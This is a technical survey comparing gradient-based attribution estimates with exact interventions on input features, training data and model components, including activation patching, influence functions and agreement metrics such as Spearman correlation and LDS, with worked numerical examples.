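# Checking gradient-based attributions against exact interventions on features, training data and model components

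## Three gradient estimates and their exact tests

An attribution method scores how much one part of a machine-learning system contributes to the system's output. Suppose a language model, a program that predicts how a text continues, completes "The Eiffel Tower stands in the city of" with "Paris". Feature attribution scores how much each word of the prompt contributed to that answer, data attribution does the same for the texts the model learned from, and component attribution for the model's internal parts, such as attention heads. Each has its own literature, although all three can be applied to the same output. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters that traces any group of generated words to the input, to human-readable concepts inside the model and to the training data.

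Each question has a direct test, which is to delete the word, retrain the model without the text, or overwrite what the attention head computed, and then measure how the output changes. Computing a gradient to predict the effect takes less compute and doesn't require making the change. The prediction is useful only to the extent that it agrees with the measured effect, and the agreement varies considerably, both between the three settings and within each.

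### Terms and notation

A feature is one piece of the input, such as a pixel of an image or a token (a word or part of a word) of a text. A training example is one item of the data the model learned from. The model learns through many small adjustments to its parameters, the millions or billions of stored numbers that determine its behaviour. A component is a part of the model itself. In a transformer, the design of most current language models, the components of interest are usually neurons, each of which computes a single number, and attention heads, which move information from one position in the text to another. A component's activation is what it computes on a given input.

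An intervention changes a feature, part of the training data or a model component, and leaves the rest alone. A gradient is a list of slopes, one for each quantity that the output depends on. Each slope is the rate at which the output changes when that quantity changes by a tiny amount. One backward pass, a sweep through the network from output to input, computes all the slopes. It takes an amount of compute comparable to a forward pass, which runs the network once from input to output.

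Now let u stand for the quantities under study and f(u) for the output, boiled down to one number. In the Eiffel Tower example that number might be the model's score for "Paris" minus its score for "Rome". Let δ be the change that an intervention makes to u. The exact effect is

Δ = f(u + δ) − f(u),

and the first-order estimate is

∇f(u)·δ,

where ∇f(u) is the gradient at the starting point. To get the estimate, multiply each slope by the change in its quantity and add up the products.

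A toy example shows how a gradient estimate can differ from the exact effect. Let f(u) = 3u₁ + u₂², with u₁ = 2 and u₂ = 1, so that the output is 7 and the slopes are 3 and 2. Setting u₁ to zero lowers the output by 6, and the estimate, the slope times the change in u₁, is also 3 × (−2) = −6. Setting u₂ to zero lowers the output by 1, but the estimate is 2 × (−1) = −2, twice the true effect. The estimate is exact for u₁ because f is linear in u₁, but f is quadratic in u₂, so the slope changes as u₂ goes from 1 to 0.

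In feature attribution, u holds the input values, such as pixel brightnesses or the vectors that represent tokens inside a language model. A network needs a value at every position, so deleting a feature means replacing it with a baseline such as zero or an average, and δ is the baseline minus the original value. With a baseline of zero, the first-order estimate is gradient times input with its sign reversed. The choice of baseline can affect the test's result because most models were never trained on blanked-out inputs. Steerling-8B is an exception because its training replaces tokens with a special mask, which can later serve as a baseline that the model was trained on.

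Data attribution fits the same form less obviously. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) gives every training example a weight that multiplies its contribution to the training loss, the error that training is meant to reduce. Here u is the list of weights, and f(u) is the output of the model trained with them. Ordinary training sets every weight to 1. Lowering one weight to 0 removes that example, so δ is −1 for that weight and 0 for the others, and the first-order estimate is the negative of the slope of f with respect to that weight. The exact test is leave-one-out retraining. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) defines its result as the model's loss on a test case after training without the example, minus the loss after training with it. A positive value means that the example helped. The gradient-based counterpart is the influence function.

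For components, u is an activation. Suppose someone runs the model on a second prompt, about the Colosseum, and records the output of one attention head. They then rerun the Eiffel Tower prompt with the recorded value in place of the head's own. This is activation patching, and the change in the model's output is Δ. Attribution patching is the gradient estimate of Δ. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) uses almost exactly the notation above for this estimate, with δ as the difference between the two activations.

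| Setting | u | δ | Cost of the exact test | Cost of the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | Input values | Baseline minus the feature's value | One forward pass per feature | One forward and one backward pass for all features |
| Data attribution | Weights on training examples, all 1 at the start | −1 for the example left out, 0 for the others | One training run per example, plus the original run | Three to five training runs per output for the exact gradient; for approximations, a cost that hardly grows with the number of outputs |
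| Component attribution | Activations | Activation on another input minus the current one | One forward pass per component | Two forward passes and one backward pass for all components |

### What the exact tests cost

The gap in compute between exact tests and gradient estimates is widest for model components. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2.7 billion neuron nodes for a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. A node here is one neuron at one position in the text, so there are about 2.6 million neurons at each of the 1,024 positions. Every exact test takes its own forward pass. If a pass took a tenth of a second, testing all the nodes one after another would take about eight and a half years for a single pair of prompts, and researchers usually want an average over many pairs. Attribution patching scores all 2.7 billion nodes with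 two forward passes and one backward pass.

In a single layer of Gemma-2-9B, researchers can check every attribution patching estimate against its exact effect, which nobody could do for all of Chinchilla. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, timed attribution patching and exact patching on single layers of the model, which have 14,336 neurons each. Attribution patching took about 0.3 seconds per layer. Patching every neuron took between 53 and 125 seconds, depending on the task, which is roughly 190 to 430 times as long. That ratio is far below 14,336, presumably because a graphics processor can run many interventions in parallel.

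Exact tests require the least computation for input features, since a 1,024-token prompt has only 1,024 tokens to delete. They require the most for training data, where leave-one-out needs n + 1 training runs for n examples. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that only industrial developers can train some leading models from scratch even once. Anyone who stores all n + 1 models can examine another output by running each model once, without further training.

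Ilyas and Engstrom put the compute needed for an exact gradient at three to five times that of training one model, but every output needs its own calculation. Take CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. For one test image, the gradient takes as much compute as three to five training runs, while leave-one-out takes 50,001 runs. For all 10,000 test images, leave-one-out still takes 50,001 runs, but the gradient takes the equivalent of 30,000 to 50,000, so most of its advantage is gone. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) try to reduce the number of gradient calculations. Each calculation can be applied to any weighted sum of outputs, so they choose a small number of sums and use the results to reconstruct approximate scores for the individual outputs.

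### One field or three

The common formula suggests that the three fields are working on one problem. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) argue for this at length in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*. In their view, the fields attribute outputs to different things but use nearly the same techniques. Covering part of an image with a grey square, retraining without an example and patching an activation are all perturbations. All three fields also use gradients, and all three fit simple linear models to the results of many perturbations and use the coefficients as scores. Integrated gradients, a feature method, and TracIn, a data method, are both inspired by the fundamental theorem of calculus, which recovers a total change by summing slopes. Integrated gradients averages slopes along a path from a baseline to the actual input, while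 TracIn adds up products of gradients over the course of training.

The same paper argues for shared evaluation, since in all three fields scores can be compared with the effects of actual removals. A researcher can keep only the high-scoring items and check whether the output is preserved, or remove them and check whether it is lost. Leave-one-out is the second procedure applied to a single item. Zhang, Han and colleagues concede that producing the counterfactual cases can require too much computation, especially for training data, and that removing items separately can miss how they interact.

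Later work gives some support to the argument for unifying these fields. The paper that made it included a table of methods with empty cells, where a technique existed in one field but not in another, and proposed filling them. One empty cell was for component methods that use the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how slopes change from point to point. Influence functions had used the Hessian for years. Zhang and Wang have since used it to correct attribution patching, through the Hessian-vector product (the matrix multiplied by a single vector), which work on data attribution had already made practical.

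In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) used influence functions to find the training texts responsible for a particular attention head. They replaced the usual test loss with a measure of how well the head does its job and restricted the calculation to the head's own parameters. They then retrained language models of 14 to 160 million parameters. Leaving out the highest-scoring texts (at most a tenth of the data) delayed or suppressed the head's development, while leaving out equally many random texts made almost no difference. Because this test compares the highest-scoring texts as a group with random ones, it is good evidence that the scores carry information but weaker evidence that any single score is accurate.

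The position paper also presents an opposing view, that feature, data and component attribution are distinct research areas that have benefited from developing separately and will continue to. Each has its own purposes and its own alternatives. Someone who wants to know which features matter can compare feature attribution with models that are interpretable by design. Data attribution can be compared with other ways of selecting a small training set, and component attribution with methods for pruning a network. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) add that different communities use the same words to mean different things. Zhang, Han and colleagues reply that this is compatible with unification, because it concerns definitions and commitments more than methods.

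The objection has little force against comparing a gradient estimate with an exact effect, because Δ and ∇f(u)·δ mean the same thing in all three settings. It has more force when deciding how much disagreement is tolerable. A person cleaning a dataset may need only a list that includes most of the worst examples, even if the scores are the wrong size. A person who claims to have found the full mechanism behind a behaviour needs to find every important component. Some users of feature attribution want a picture that makes sense to a domain expert, which is a different goal from predicting the result of a deletion.

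### Where the gradient itself is uncertain

The settings share a notation but still differ in one way. For inputs and activations, f is the trained network, a fixed chain of operations, so a backward pass computes its slopes exactly, apart from rounding. If the estimate then misses the measured effect, the error comes from extrapolating the slope in a straight line.

For training data, f includes the whole training run, which consists of thousands of updates that each start from the result of the previous one. Ilyas and Engstrom explain that a short formula gives the gradient when training minimises a convex (bowl-shaped) loss, as in linear regression. Deep networks have no such formula, so most methods approximate the gradient and then use it to approximate the effect. When an influence score does not match the result of retraining, the error may come from the gradient or the extrapolation,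 and the mismatch alone is not enough to tell which.

The exact calculation of Ilyas and Engstrom removes the second possibility by working backwards through every update, but it has limits besides the amount of computation it requires. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) applied it to the full training run of an 86-million-parameter language model. The numbers in the calculation grew by 0.4 to 0.5 percent at each step, and after 30,518 steps 44.7 percent of the scores were no longer finite. The calculation stayed stable over short stretches of training.

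## Why a gradient estimate can differ from the exact effect

Even when the gradient and its extrapolation are accurate, an estimate can disagree with an exact test because the test measured something other than what the gradient estimates, or measured it with a lot of noise. A correlation of 0.3 between estimates and measured effects could reflect any combination of problems with the gradient, the extrapolation and the test, so a researcher can't tell from it alone whether to compute a better gradient, make smaller changes or choose a different test.

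### Three sources of disagreement

| Source | What goes wrong | Example | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong gradient | The computed slope is not the slope of f at the starting point | An influence function that relies on a rough approximation of the inverse Hessian | A more exact calculation |
| Linearisation error | The slope is correct at u but changes between u and u + δ | Patching an attention score that starts in a flat region | Smaller changes, or information about f away from the starting point |
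| Reference mismatch | The test measures a different quantity, or a noisy version of the right one | Retraining from a new random starting point | A different test, or an average over repeated tests |

*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) splits the disagreement between influence functions and retraining into five parts. Solver error is a case of a wrong gradient, because practical algorithms only approximate the inverse-Hessian-vector product that the formula needs. Linearisation error is the second part. The other three are reference mismatches. Influence functions describe how a trained model would shift from its current parameters, whereas leave-one-out retraining usually starts from scratch. They also include a damping term, which keeps the Hessian invertible but amounts to a penalty on moving far from the current parameters.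 Finally, they assume that training has converged. Most people stop earlier, so further training would change the model even if no data were removed.

The mismatches outweighed the other two parts in every neural network that Bae and colleagues tried. For a small network trained on handwritten digits, the influence estimates had a correlation of −0.55 with the results of retraining from scratch, and 0.98 with a reference that includes all three differences. They deleted only 20 examples, one at a time, but sampling error is unlikely to explain a gap that wide. Whether these differences count as mismatches depends on what the user wants to know. Someone who wants to predict the result of retraining can fairly call them errors in the gradient.

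Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, describe a similar problem with deletion tests on images. A network's score may drop because the altered pixels mattered, or because the altered image is unlike any in the training data. They could not think of an empirical test that separated artefacts of the altered images from a misbehaving model or a misbehaving attribution method, so they turned to axioms. This problem matters less when the task is only to predict Δ for a stated baseline, because the network still produces an output for the unnatural image and a good estimate should predict it. The problem returns when someone interprets that Δ as the importance of the pixels in ordinary images.

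Shrinking the intervention can help distinguish a wrong gradient from linearisation error. For example, one can move an activation one hundredth of the way to its new value, measure the change in the output and multiply that change by 100. If the gradient is right, the result should be close to the first-order estimate, because a smooth function is nearly linear over such a short distance.

There is a limit to how far this can go. Erramilli (2026), in *Mechanistic Tomography*, considers a change of size ε along a direction d and divides the measured effect by ε. The gap between this result and the first-order estimate is at most

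(L/2)·ε·‖d‖² + τ/ε + ν.

Here L is an upper limit on the size of the Hessian, τ is any error in the measured difference, and ν is the remaining sampling error. The first term shrinks as ε gets smaller, but the second grows. If L‖d‖² is 1, τ is 0.0002 and ν is zero, the bound is about 0.5 for a full-sized change (ε = 1), 0.02 for ε = 0.02, and 0.2 for ε = 0.001. In a fixed network τ can be tiny, so the check works well. The check is much harder for training data, where slightly down-weighting one example may change the model less than a new random seed does.

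### The Taylor expansion

For a smooth function, the Taylor expansion writes the exact effect as the first-order estimate plus corrections:

Δ = ∇f(u)·δ + ½ δᵀHδ + R.

If the gradient is correct, the linearisation error is ½ δᵀHδ + R, where H is the Hessian at the starting point and R is the remainder. The number δᵀHδ describes how fast the slope along δ changes as u moves in that direction.

The earlier toy function contained the term u₂², with u₂ = 1. Its second derivative is 2, so for δ = −1 the Hessian term is ½ × 2 × 1 = 1. This equals the gap between the estimate of −2 and the true effect of −1, and the remainder is zero because the function is quadratic. If u₂ moves only halfway, from 1 to 0.5, the estimate halves to −1 and the error falls to a quarter, 0.25.

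This is why error usually grows with the size of the change, even as a proportion of the estimate. Doubling δ doubles the first-order estimate but quadruples the Hessian term. The remainder after these two terms can grow faster still. Zhang and Wang bound it by L₃‖δ‖³/6, where ‖δ‖ is the length of the change and L₃ limits how quickly the Hessian varies along the path. They checked this bound by patching attention heads, and it held for 82 percent of the cases in GPT-2 (a small, older language model) and 95 percent in Gemma-2-2B. They estimated L₃ from only three points on each path and could easily have set it too low, so the exceptions don't contradict the theorem.

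The omitted terms can matter a lot, as they did for one GPT-2 attention head when the model completed sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". Exact patching ranked the head seventh of 144, but attribution patching underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked it 27th. The Hessian term was about 1.3 times the size of the first-order estimate, which is enough to change the ranking substantially, but higher-order terms still account for a good part of the gap.

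On the same task in Pythia-410M, the changes were so large that adding the Hessian term made the estimates less accurate. Zhang and Wang found that the average error on the five most important heads rose from 22 to 47 percent of the range of exact effects. A Taylor expansion approximates a function near one point, and far from that point two terms are not necessarily more accurate than one.

Zhang and Wang argue that the curvature comes mainly from the network downstream of the patched component and has little to do with the component's own activation function. Across three model families, the curvature of the output was 2 to 66 times that of the activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). A correction based on the activation function alone gave errors above 750 percent, but this test may be a little unfair because the correction, as they write it, leaves out the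 slope from the neuron to the output. The low correlation is more convincing, and it fits with how a transformer works, because a patched activation passes through every later attention and normalisation step before it reaches the output.

Linearisation error also differs from noise in that it recurs across prompts. In a demonstration on GPT-2, Zhang and colleagues found that four components accounted for 80 percent of the total error. Components that attribution patching misjudged on one set of prompts tended to show similar errors on another. Averaging over more prompts reduces random errors in a reference but can leave linearisation error in place.

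### Saturation and the starting point

The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. It is S-shaped, steepest at x = 0 and nearly flat at both ends. Its slope is σ(x)(1 − σ(x)), which is 0.25 at x = 0 and about 0.018 at x = 4.

| Start | End | Exact change | Gradient estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | −0.482 | −0.071 |
| 0 | 4 | 0.482 | 1.000 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.231 | 0.250 |
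| 0 | 0.5 | 0.122 | 0.125 |

When x goes from 4 to 0, the function falls from 0.982 to 0.5. The gradient at x = 4 is about 0.0177, so the gradient estimate of the change is 0.0177 × (−4) ≈ −0.071, which misses about 85 percent of the actual change. The estimate is too small because the function is saturated at x = 4. It is nearly flat there, so a tiny change in x has almost no effect, even though moving x all the way to 0 has a large one.

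In the opposite direction, the estimate is 0.25 × 4 = 1.0, more than twice the true change. It implies a final value of 1.5, but the logistic function is always below 1. Swapping the endpoints only changes the sign of the exact effect, but it turns the gradient estimate from a severe underestimate into a severe overestimate.

The Hessian would not reveal the overestimate, because the second derivative at 0 is zero and the entire error is in the remainder. The size of the change is more informative. The estimate is about 2 percent too high for a change from 0 to 0.5, and about 8 percent too high for a change from 0 to 1.

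The logistic function also appears in attention. For each position in a text, an attention head assigns weights to the available positions using a softmax, a function that turns a list of scores into proportions that add up to 1. Each score compares a query from the position receiving information with a key from the position that may supply it. Kramár and colleagues point out that if only one key varies, the softmax reduces to a logistic function of that key's score. A head that already puts 98 percent of its weight on one token corresponds to x = 4. In Pythia-12B, Kramár and colleagues found that many of the important components that attribution patching missed were keys and queries whose patches changed the attention weights considerably.

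That seems to conflict with Zhang and Wang's emphasis on the downstream network, but the two papers patched different things. One patched keys and queries, which feed straight into a softmax, while Zhang and Wang patched the outputs of attention heads and the inputs of neurons.

The estimate also depends on where the researcher measures the change. Suppose the logistic function is one step inside a larger network. Changing its input from 4 to 0 has the same effect on the network as changing its output from 0.982 to 0.5. But using the slope at the input introduces an error from the function's curvature, which using the slope at the output avoids. Kramár and colleagues patched the outputs of neurons for this reason, to make the estimate more accurate.

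Researchers who patch activations also have to choose a direction. They can run the original prompt and insert an activation from the altered one (noising), or run the altered prompt and insert an activation from the original (denoising). Kramár and colleagues evaluated their corrected version of attribution patching on a task like the Mary and John one. It looked notably worse for denoising, and they couldn't satisfactorily explain why. Different amounts of saturation at the two starting points could cause this, but nobody has shown that they did.

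*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) takes the gradient at the midpoint between the two states, rather than at the starting point, in its first-order analysis of activation patching. For the logistic function, the slope at the midpoint (x = 2) gives an estimate of 0.42 when x moves from 0 to 4 and −0.42 when it moves from 4 to 0. Both estimates are about 13 percent too small in magnitude, so the size of the error no longer depends on the direction. Averaging the gradient over the whole path extends this idea.

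### Opposing pathways

An estimate can also be far off when every part of it is nearly right. A component may affect the output directly and also through later components, and these effects can have opposite signs. Suppose the direct effect is +1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, for a total of 0.10. If the gradient estimate is correct for the direct effect but overstates the indirect one by 10 percent, the indirect estimate is −0.99 and the total is 0.01, which is 90 percent too low. Understating the indirect effect by 10 percent would instead give a total of 0.19, nearly twice the true value.

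The error from cancellation depends on how large the individual effects are compared with their sum. Kramár and colleagues measured this with the ratio of the direct effect to the total effect, which is 10 in the example above. Among components of Pythia-12B that had any direct effect, the median ratio was 0.77. They also examined the three neurons that attribution patching had most seriously underestimated and that a correction for cancellation recovered. Two had ratios of 5.35 and 12.2, which is consistent with cancellation. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation there must have been between indirect pathways.

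This kind of cancellation sometimes happens because later components compensate for a change in an earlier one, so the indirect effect offsets part of the direct effect. The example involves an intervention on only one component. Removing several at once raises a separate problem, because their effects can interact.

### Kinks

Many networks use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. Its graph consists of two straight lines that meet at a kink. Sundararajan and colleagues use a one-variable network to show what this does to gradients:

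f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x).

The function f(x) = min(x, 1) equals x up to x = 1 and stays at 1 after that. With an input of 2 and a baseline of 0, deleting the input changes the output from 1 to 0, so Δ = −1. But the slope at x = 2 is zero, so the first-order estimate is 0 × (−2) = 0. Adding more terms to the Taylor expansion would not help, because the Hessian and all higher derivatives are also zero there, and the expansion describes only the flat piece. The earlier bound on the remainder does not apply either, since it requires the function to be smooth between the endpoints.

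If we start from 0 instead, the slope is 1 and the estimate is 2, twice the true change of 1. The estimate depends on the starting point, as in the logistic example, even though the function has no curvature at either end.

Sundararajan and colleagues say the zero score violates an axiom they call sensitivity, under which a feature should get a non-zero attribution if changing only that feature from its baseline value changes the model's output. They say that in practice, gradients without this property can highlight irrelevant features.

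A network made only of linear steps and ReLUs is piecewise linear. The first-order estimate is exact if the straight path from u to u + δ stays within one piece, so any linearisation error comes from kinks along the path. A deep network can have a great many kinks, and slopes at nearby points may then be nearly unrelated, a problem called gradient shattering. The raw gradient may be correct at u but apply only within a region much smaller than δ. *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* (2026) gives gradient shattering as a reason to distrust raw gradients as predictors of intervention effects. It replaces them with modified gradients, citing earlier evidence that these estimate patching effects in language models more accurately.

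Most recent language models use smooth activation functions instead of ReLUs, and the Taylor bound can apply to them. But when an intervention moves a unit's input across the smoothed corner by much more than the corner's width, the gradient estimate has much the same error as it would with a ReLU.

### Conditions that predict large errors

Large changes are the easiest condition to check, because attribution patching already computes δ. The size of a change matters most where the function is strongly curved. Normalisation, for example, rescales a vector to a fixed length. If patching replaces a vector of length 1 that points east with one of the same length that points north, normalisation to length 1 leaves both unchanged, but the linear estimate points north-east and is about 40 percent too long. Patching a single neuron rarely turns the model's internal state that far, but patching an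 entire layer might. Kramár and colleagues therefore expect gradient estimates to be less reliable for whole layers than for neurons or heads. Similarly, Bae and colleagues found that linearisation error rose sharply as they removed a larger share of the training examples.

The error from a large change can be fairly regular. In one of Erramilli's experiments, multiplying all the gradient estimates by a single fitted number raised their R² (the share of variation they explained) from 0.818 to 0.960. This correction can't fix an estimate of zero, because zero multiplied by any number is still zero.

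A saturated starting point is often visible in the forward pass, for example as an attention weight close to 0 or 1. A small gradient alone can mean either that a component is unimportant or that its effect starts from a flat region. In the second case, the gradient underestimates the effect. Underestimates are more troublesome than overestimates because exact tests on the highest-scoring components expose overestimates, but a component with a score near zero may never be tested.

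The total gradient adds together the contributions of all pathways through the network, so opposing contributions can cancel without being detected. Detecting them requires separate gradients for different pathways. The amount of cancellation also varies between prompts, and Kramár and colleagues found that correcting for it helped less when they averaged over many prompts.

A kink between the endpoints may have no effect on the derivatives at the starting point. In the ReLU example, a researcher could compute every derivative at x = 2 and still not know that deletion changes the output. To find out, they would have to evaluate the function or its gradient somewhere below x = 1.

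## Ways to measure agreement and what each one misses

Once a researcher has both an estimate and an exact effect for every feature, training example or component, they still have to boil the comparison down to a few numbers. The same estimates can look excellent on one measure and useless on another. Take five components, A to E. Removing them one at a time lowers a model's output by 5, 3, 1, 0.2 and 0.1, and the gradient estimates of these falls are 0, 6, 2, 0.4 and 0.2. (To keep the signs simple, a fall counts as a positive effect here.)

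| Component | Exact effect | Estimate | Exact rank | Estimated rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| B | 3 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| D | 0.2 | 0.4 | 4 | 3 |
| E | 0.1 | 0.2 | 5 | 4 |

The estimates for B to E are exactly double the true effects, so they are in the right order. A is the most important component, but its estimate is zero, which can happen when a component starts in a flat region, where the gradient is zero.

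### Correlation, slope and rank

Write Δᵢ for the exact effect of item i, gᵢ for its estimate, and Δ̄ and ḡ for the averages. The Pearson correlation is

r = Σ(Δᵢ − Δ̄)(gᵢ − ḡ) / √[Σ(Δᵢ − Δ̄)² · Σ(gᵢ − ḡ)²].

Pearson's r equals 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising straight line. It is 0.19 for the five components and would be 1 without A. Multiplying every estimate by the same positive number leaves r unchanged, so it suits someone who wants to predict the sizes of effects and is willing to rescale the estimates first. For the same reason, it can't show that the estimates for B to E are too large.

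The regression slope can. Fitting a line to the estimates as a function of the exact effects gives a slope of

Σ(Δᵢ − Δ̄)(gᵢ − ḡ) / Σ(Δᵢ − Δ̄)².

This is 2 for B to E, but 0.23 for all five. Someone who saw only the 0.23 would conclude that the estimates are about a quarter of the exact values, when four of the five are double the exact values.

A researcher who wants a multiplier to correct the estimates would instead regress the exact effects on the estimates, with the line through the origin and slope ΣgᵢΔᵢ / Σgᵢ². The slope is 0.5, which is the right correction for B to E. Including A doesn't change it, because an estimate of zero adds nothing to either sum. A correction factor can therefore look stable even when the estimates miss the most important item.

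Spearman rank correlation replaces the values with their ranks. If dᵢ is the difference between the two ranks of item i, and there are N items and no ties, then

ρ = 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / (N(N² − 1)).

A falls four places and the others each rise by one, so Σdᵢ² = 16 + 4 = 20 and ρ = 1 − 120/120 = 0. Spearman is appropriate when only the order matters. Here the estimates put four of the five components in the correct order relative to one another, but a value of 0 could suggest that they carry no information about the order.

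### Error, sign and recall

The mean absolute error is (1/N)Σ|gᵢ − Δᵢ|, in the same units as the output. It is useful when the predicted effects need to be right without rescaling. In the example it is 1.86. Estimating zero for every component would also give 1.86, because doubling an effect is as large an error as missing it. Halving all the estimates reduces the error to 1.00 without changing either correlation.

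Relative errors make different models and outputs easier to compare. Zhang and colleagues divide the total absolute error by the total absolute effect, which gives 100 percent here. To focus on the important items, one can compute |gᵢ − Δᵢ| / |Δᵢ| for the largest exact effects only, which is also 100 percent for each of A, B and C. Keeping the sign separates the missed component (−100 percent) from the doubled ones (+100 percent). However, an estimate 4.4 times too small, like that of the GPT-2 head described earlier, has a relative error of 77 percent, while one 4.4 times too large has an error of 340 percent. An average of relative errors therefore gives overestimates more weight, even though underestimates are harder to discover.

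Sign agreement is the share of items for which gᵢ and Δᵢ have the same sign. It is 4 out of 5 here, if an estimate of zero counts as wrong. Someone deciding whether a training example helps or harms the model needs to know the sign first. But sign agreement gives tiny effects, whose signs hardly matter, as much weight as large ones.

Recall of the top k is the share of the k largest exact effects that are also among the k largest estimates, usually by absolute size. In the example it is 0 for k = 1, 1/2 for k = 2 and 2/3 for k = 3. It suits a researcher who will use the estimates to pick a shortlist and then test that shortlist exactly, since a wrong size does no harm and a false alarm adds only one more test. But recall doesn't depend on which item is missing, so the top three would still score 2/3 if C were missing instead of A. Adding up the exact effects shows how much was missed. The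 estimated top three, B, C and D, have a combined exact effect of 4.2, against 9 for the true top three.

### Deletion curves

A deletion curve applies the same idea to every shortlist length. The researcher removes items cumulatively, starting with the highest estimate, and plots the output after each removal. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, give the formula for the area over the curve after L removals, which they average over many images:

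AOPC = (1/(L + 1)) Σₖ₌₁ᴸ [f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾)],

where x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the input after k removals. A larger area over the curve, or a smaller area under it, means that the output fell faster. If the effects of A to E simply add up, removing them in the estimated order lowers the output by 3, 4, 4.2, 4.3 and finally 9.3, for an area of 4.13. The correct order gives 6.75. A random order gives 4.65 on average, so missing A makes the estimates worse than chance on this measure.

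The area under a deletion curve is useful for deciding which items to remove together for the greatest effect. It depends on the order of the estimates, not their sizes, and on where the deletions stop. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Ceolini and colleagues, 2017) plots deletion curves for integrated gradients and occlusion on an image of a handwritten zero. Occlusion sets one pixel at a time to zero and measures the change in the output, so its scores are exact single-pixel effects. The output changed faster under occlusion at first, but after about 20 pixels it had changed more under integrated gradients, so ranking pixels by their exact separate effects did not give the best order for removing many of them.

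### Thousands of near-zero items

Real comparisons often involve thousands of components, most of which have almost no effect. Suppose the model has 9,995 more components, each with an exact effect below a millionth. The estimates again double these effects, preserving their order, and A now ranks last of 10,000 because its estimate is zero.

| Measure | Five components | 10,000 components |
|---|---|---|
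| Pearson correlation | 0.19 | 0.54 |
| Slope of estimates on exact effects | 0.23 | 0.57 |
| Spearman correlation | 0 | 0.9994 |
| Mean absolute error | 1.86 | 0.0009 |
| Relative error on the three largest effects | 100% | 100% |
| Sign agreement | 80% | 99.99% |
| Recall of the top three | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Area over the deletion curve, first five removals | 61% of the best possible | 49% of the best possible |

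Nothing about A to E has changed, but Spearman has gone from 0 to almost 1. In general, if an estimate puts the m most important of N items last and otherwise keeps the right order, then

ρ = 1 − 6m(N − m) / (N² − 1).

An estimate that misses the ten most important of 10,000 components can still have a Spearman correlation of 0.994. Spearman can also be near zero when the important components are ranked correctly: if the estimates ranked A to E perfectly and put the 9,995 negligible components in random order, the expected correlation would be about 0.0015. Pearson depends much more on the large effects, but adding the negligible components still raises it from 0.19 to 0.54, because they pull both averages close to zero and B then counts as strong agreement.

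Mean absolute error can also depend mostly on unimportant components. Zhang and colleagues compared two ways of using exact tests on neurons in Gemma-2-9B to improve attribution patching. One had a mean absolute error 17 to 26 percent lower than the other, but both found nearly all of the ten largest effects. The lower error came from slightly better estimates for thousands of neurons that neither method had tested exactly.

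One remedy is to compute the measures only over items whose exact effect exceeds some threshold. A researcher who instead discarded items with near-zero estimates would drop A and report a perfect correlation for the remaining four.

### The same subset test in three fields

Most of these measures compare items one at a time, but many users want to remove a group, such as a few hundred mislabelled examples or all the components outside a proposed mechanism. Researchers have developed nearly the same test of group removal for features, training data and model components. They remove random groups, measure the output each time, predict it by adding up individual scores, and correlate the predictions with the measurements.

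For input features, Ancona and colleagues define a property they call sensitivity-n. A method has it if, for every set S of n features,

Σᵢ∈S aᵢ = f(x) − f(x with S removed),

where aᵢ is the attribution score of feature i. Occlusion satisfies this for n = 1 by construction, and integrated gradients satisfies it when S contains every feature. Ancona and colleagues proved that none of the methods they studied satisfies it for all n unless the model behaves linearly. One score per feature is not enough to describe how features interact. They therefore measured how nearly the equation holds, using the Pearson correlation between the two sides over 100 random sets of each size. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) adapts the test to remove whole segments of an image instead of scattered pixels.

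For training data, the test grew out of Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, who trained hundreds of thousands of image classifiers on random subsets of a dataset. For each test image, they fitted a linear function that predicts the model's output from which training examples were present. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, then used random subsets to evaluate any attribution method, whether or not it involves such a fit. They call the result the linear datamodeling score, or LDS. For a test example z, training subsets S₁ to Sₘ of equal size, and scores τᵢ,

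LDS(τ, z) = ρ({f(z; θ(Sⱼ))}, {Σᵢ∈Sⱼ τᵢ}),

where θ(Sⱼ) stands for the parameters after training on Sⱼ, and ρ is the Spearman correlation over the m subsets. Park and colleagues computed it as follows:

1. Draw 100 random subsets, each containing half of the training set.
2. Train five models on each subset and average their outputs on z.
3. Add up the scores of the examples in each subset.
4. Compute the rank correlation between the 100 sums and the 100 average outputs.
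5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for 2,000 test examples, reusing the same 500 models, and average the correlations.

In *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024) set the parameters of random groups of model components to zero. Their method, COAR (component attribution via regression), fits a linear function to the results and uses the coefficients as the components' scores. They evaluated it on new random groups.

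| | Sensitivity-n | LDS | COAR's evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items removed | Input features | Training examples | Model components, such as convolution filters |
| Size of each removal | One feature to about 80% of them | Usually half | Mostly 5 to 15% |
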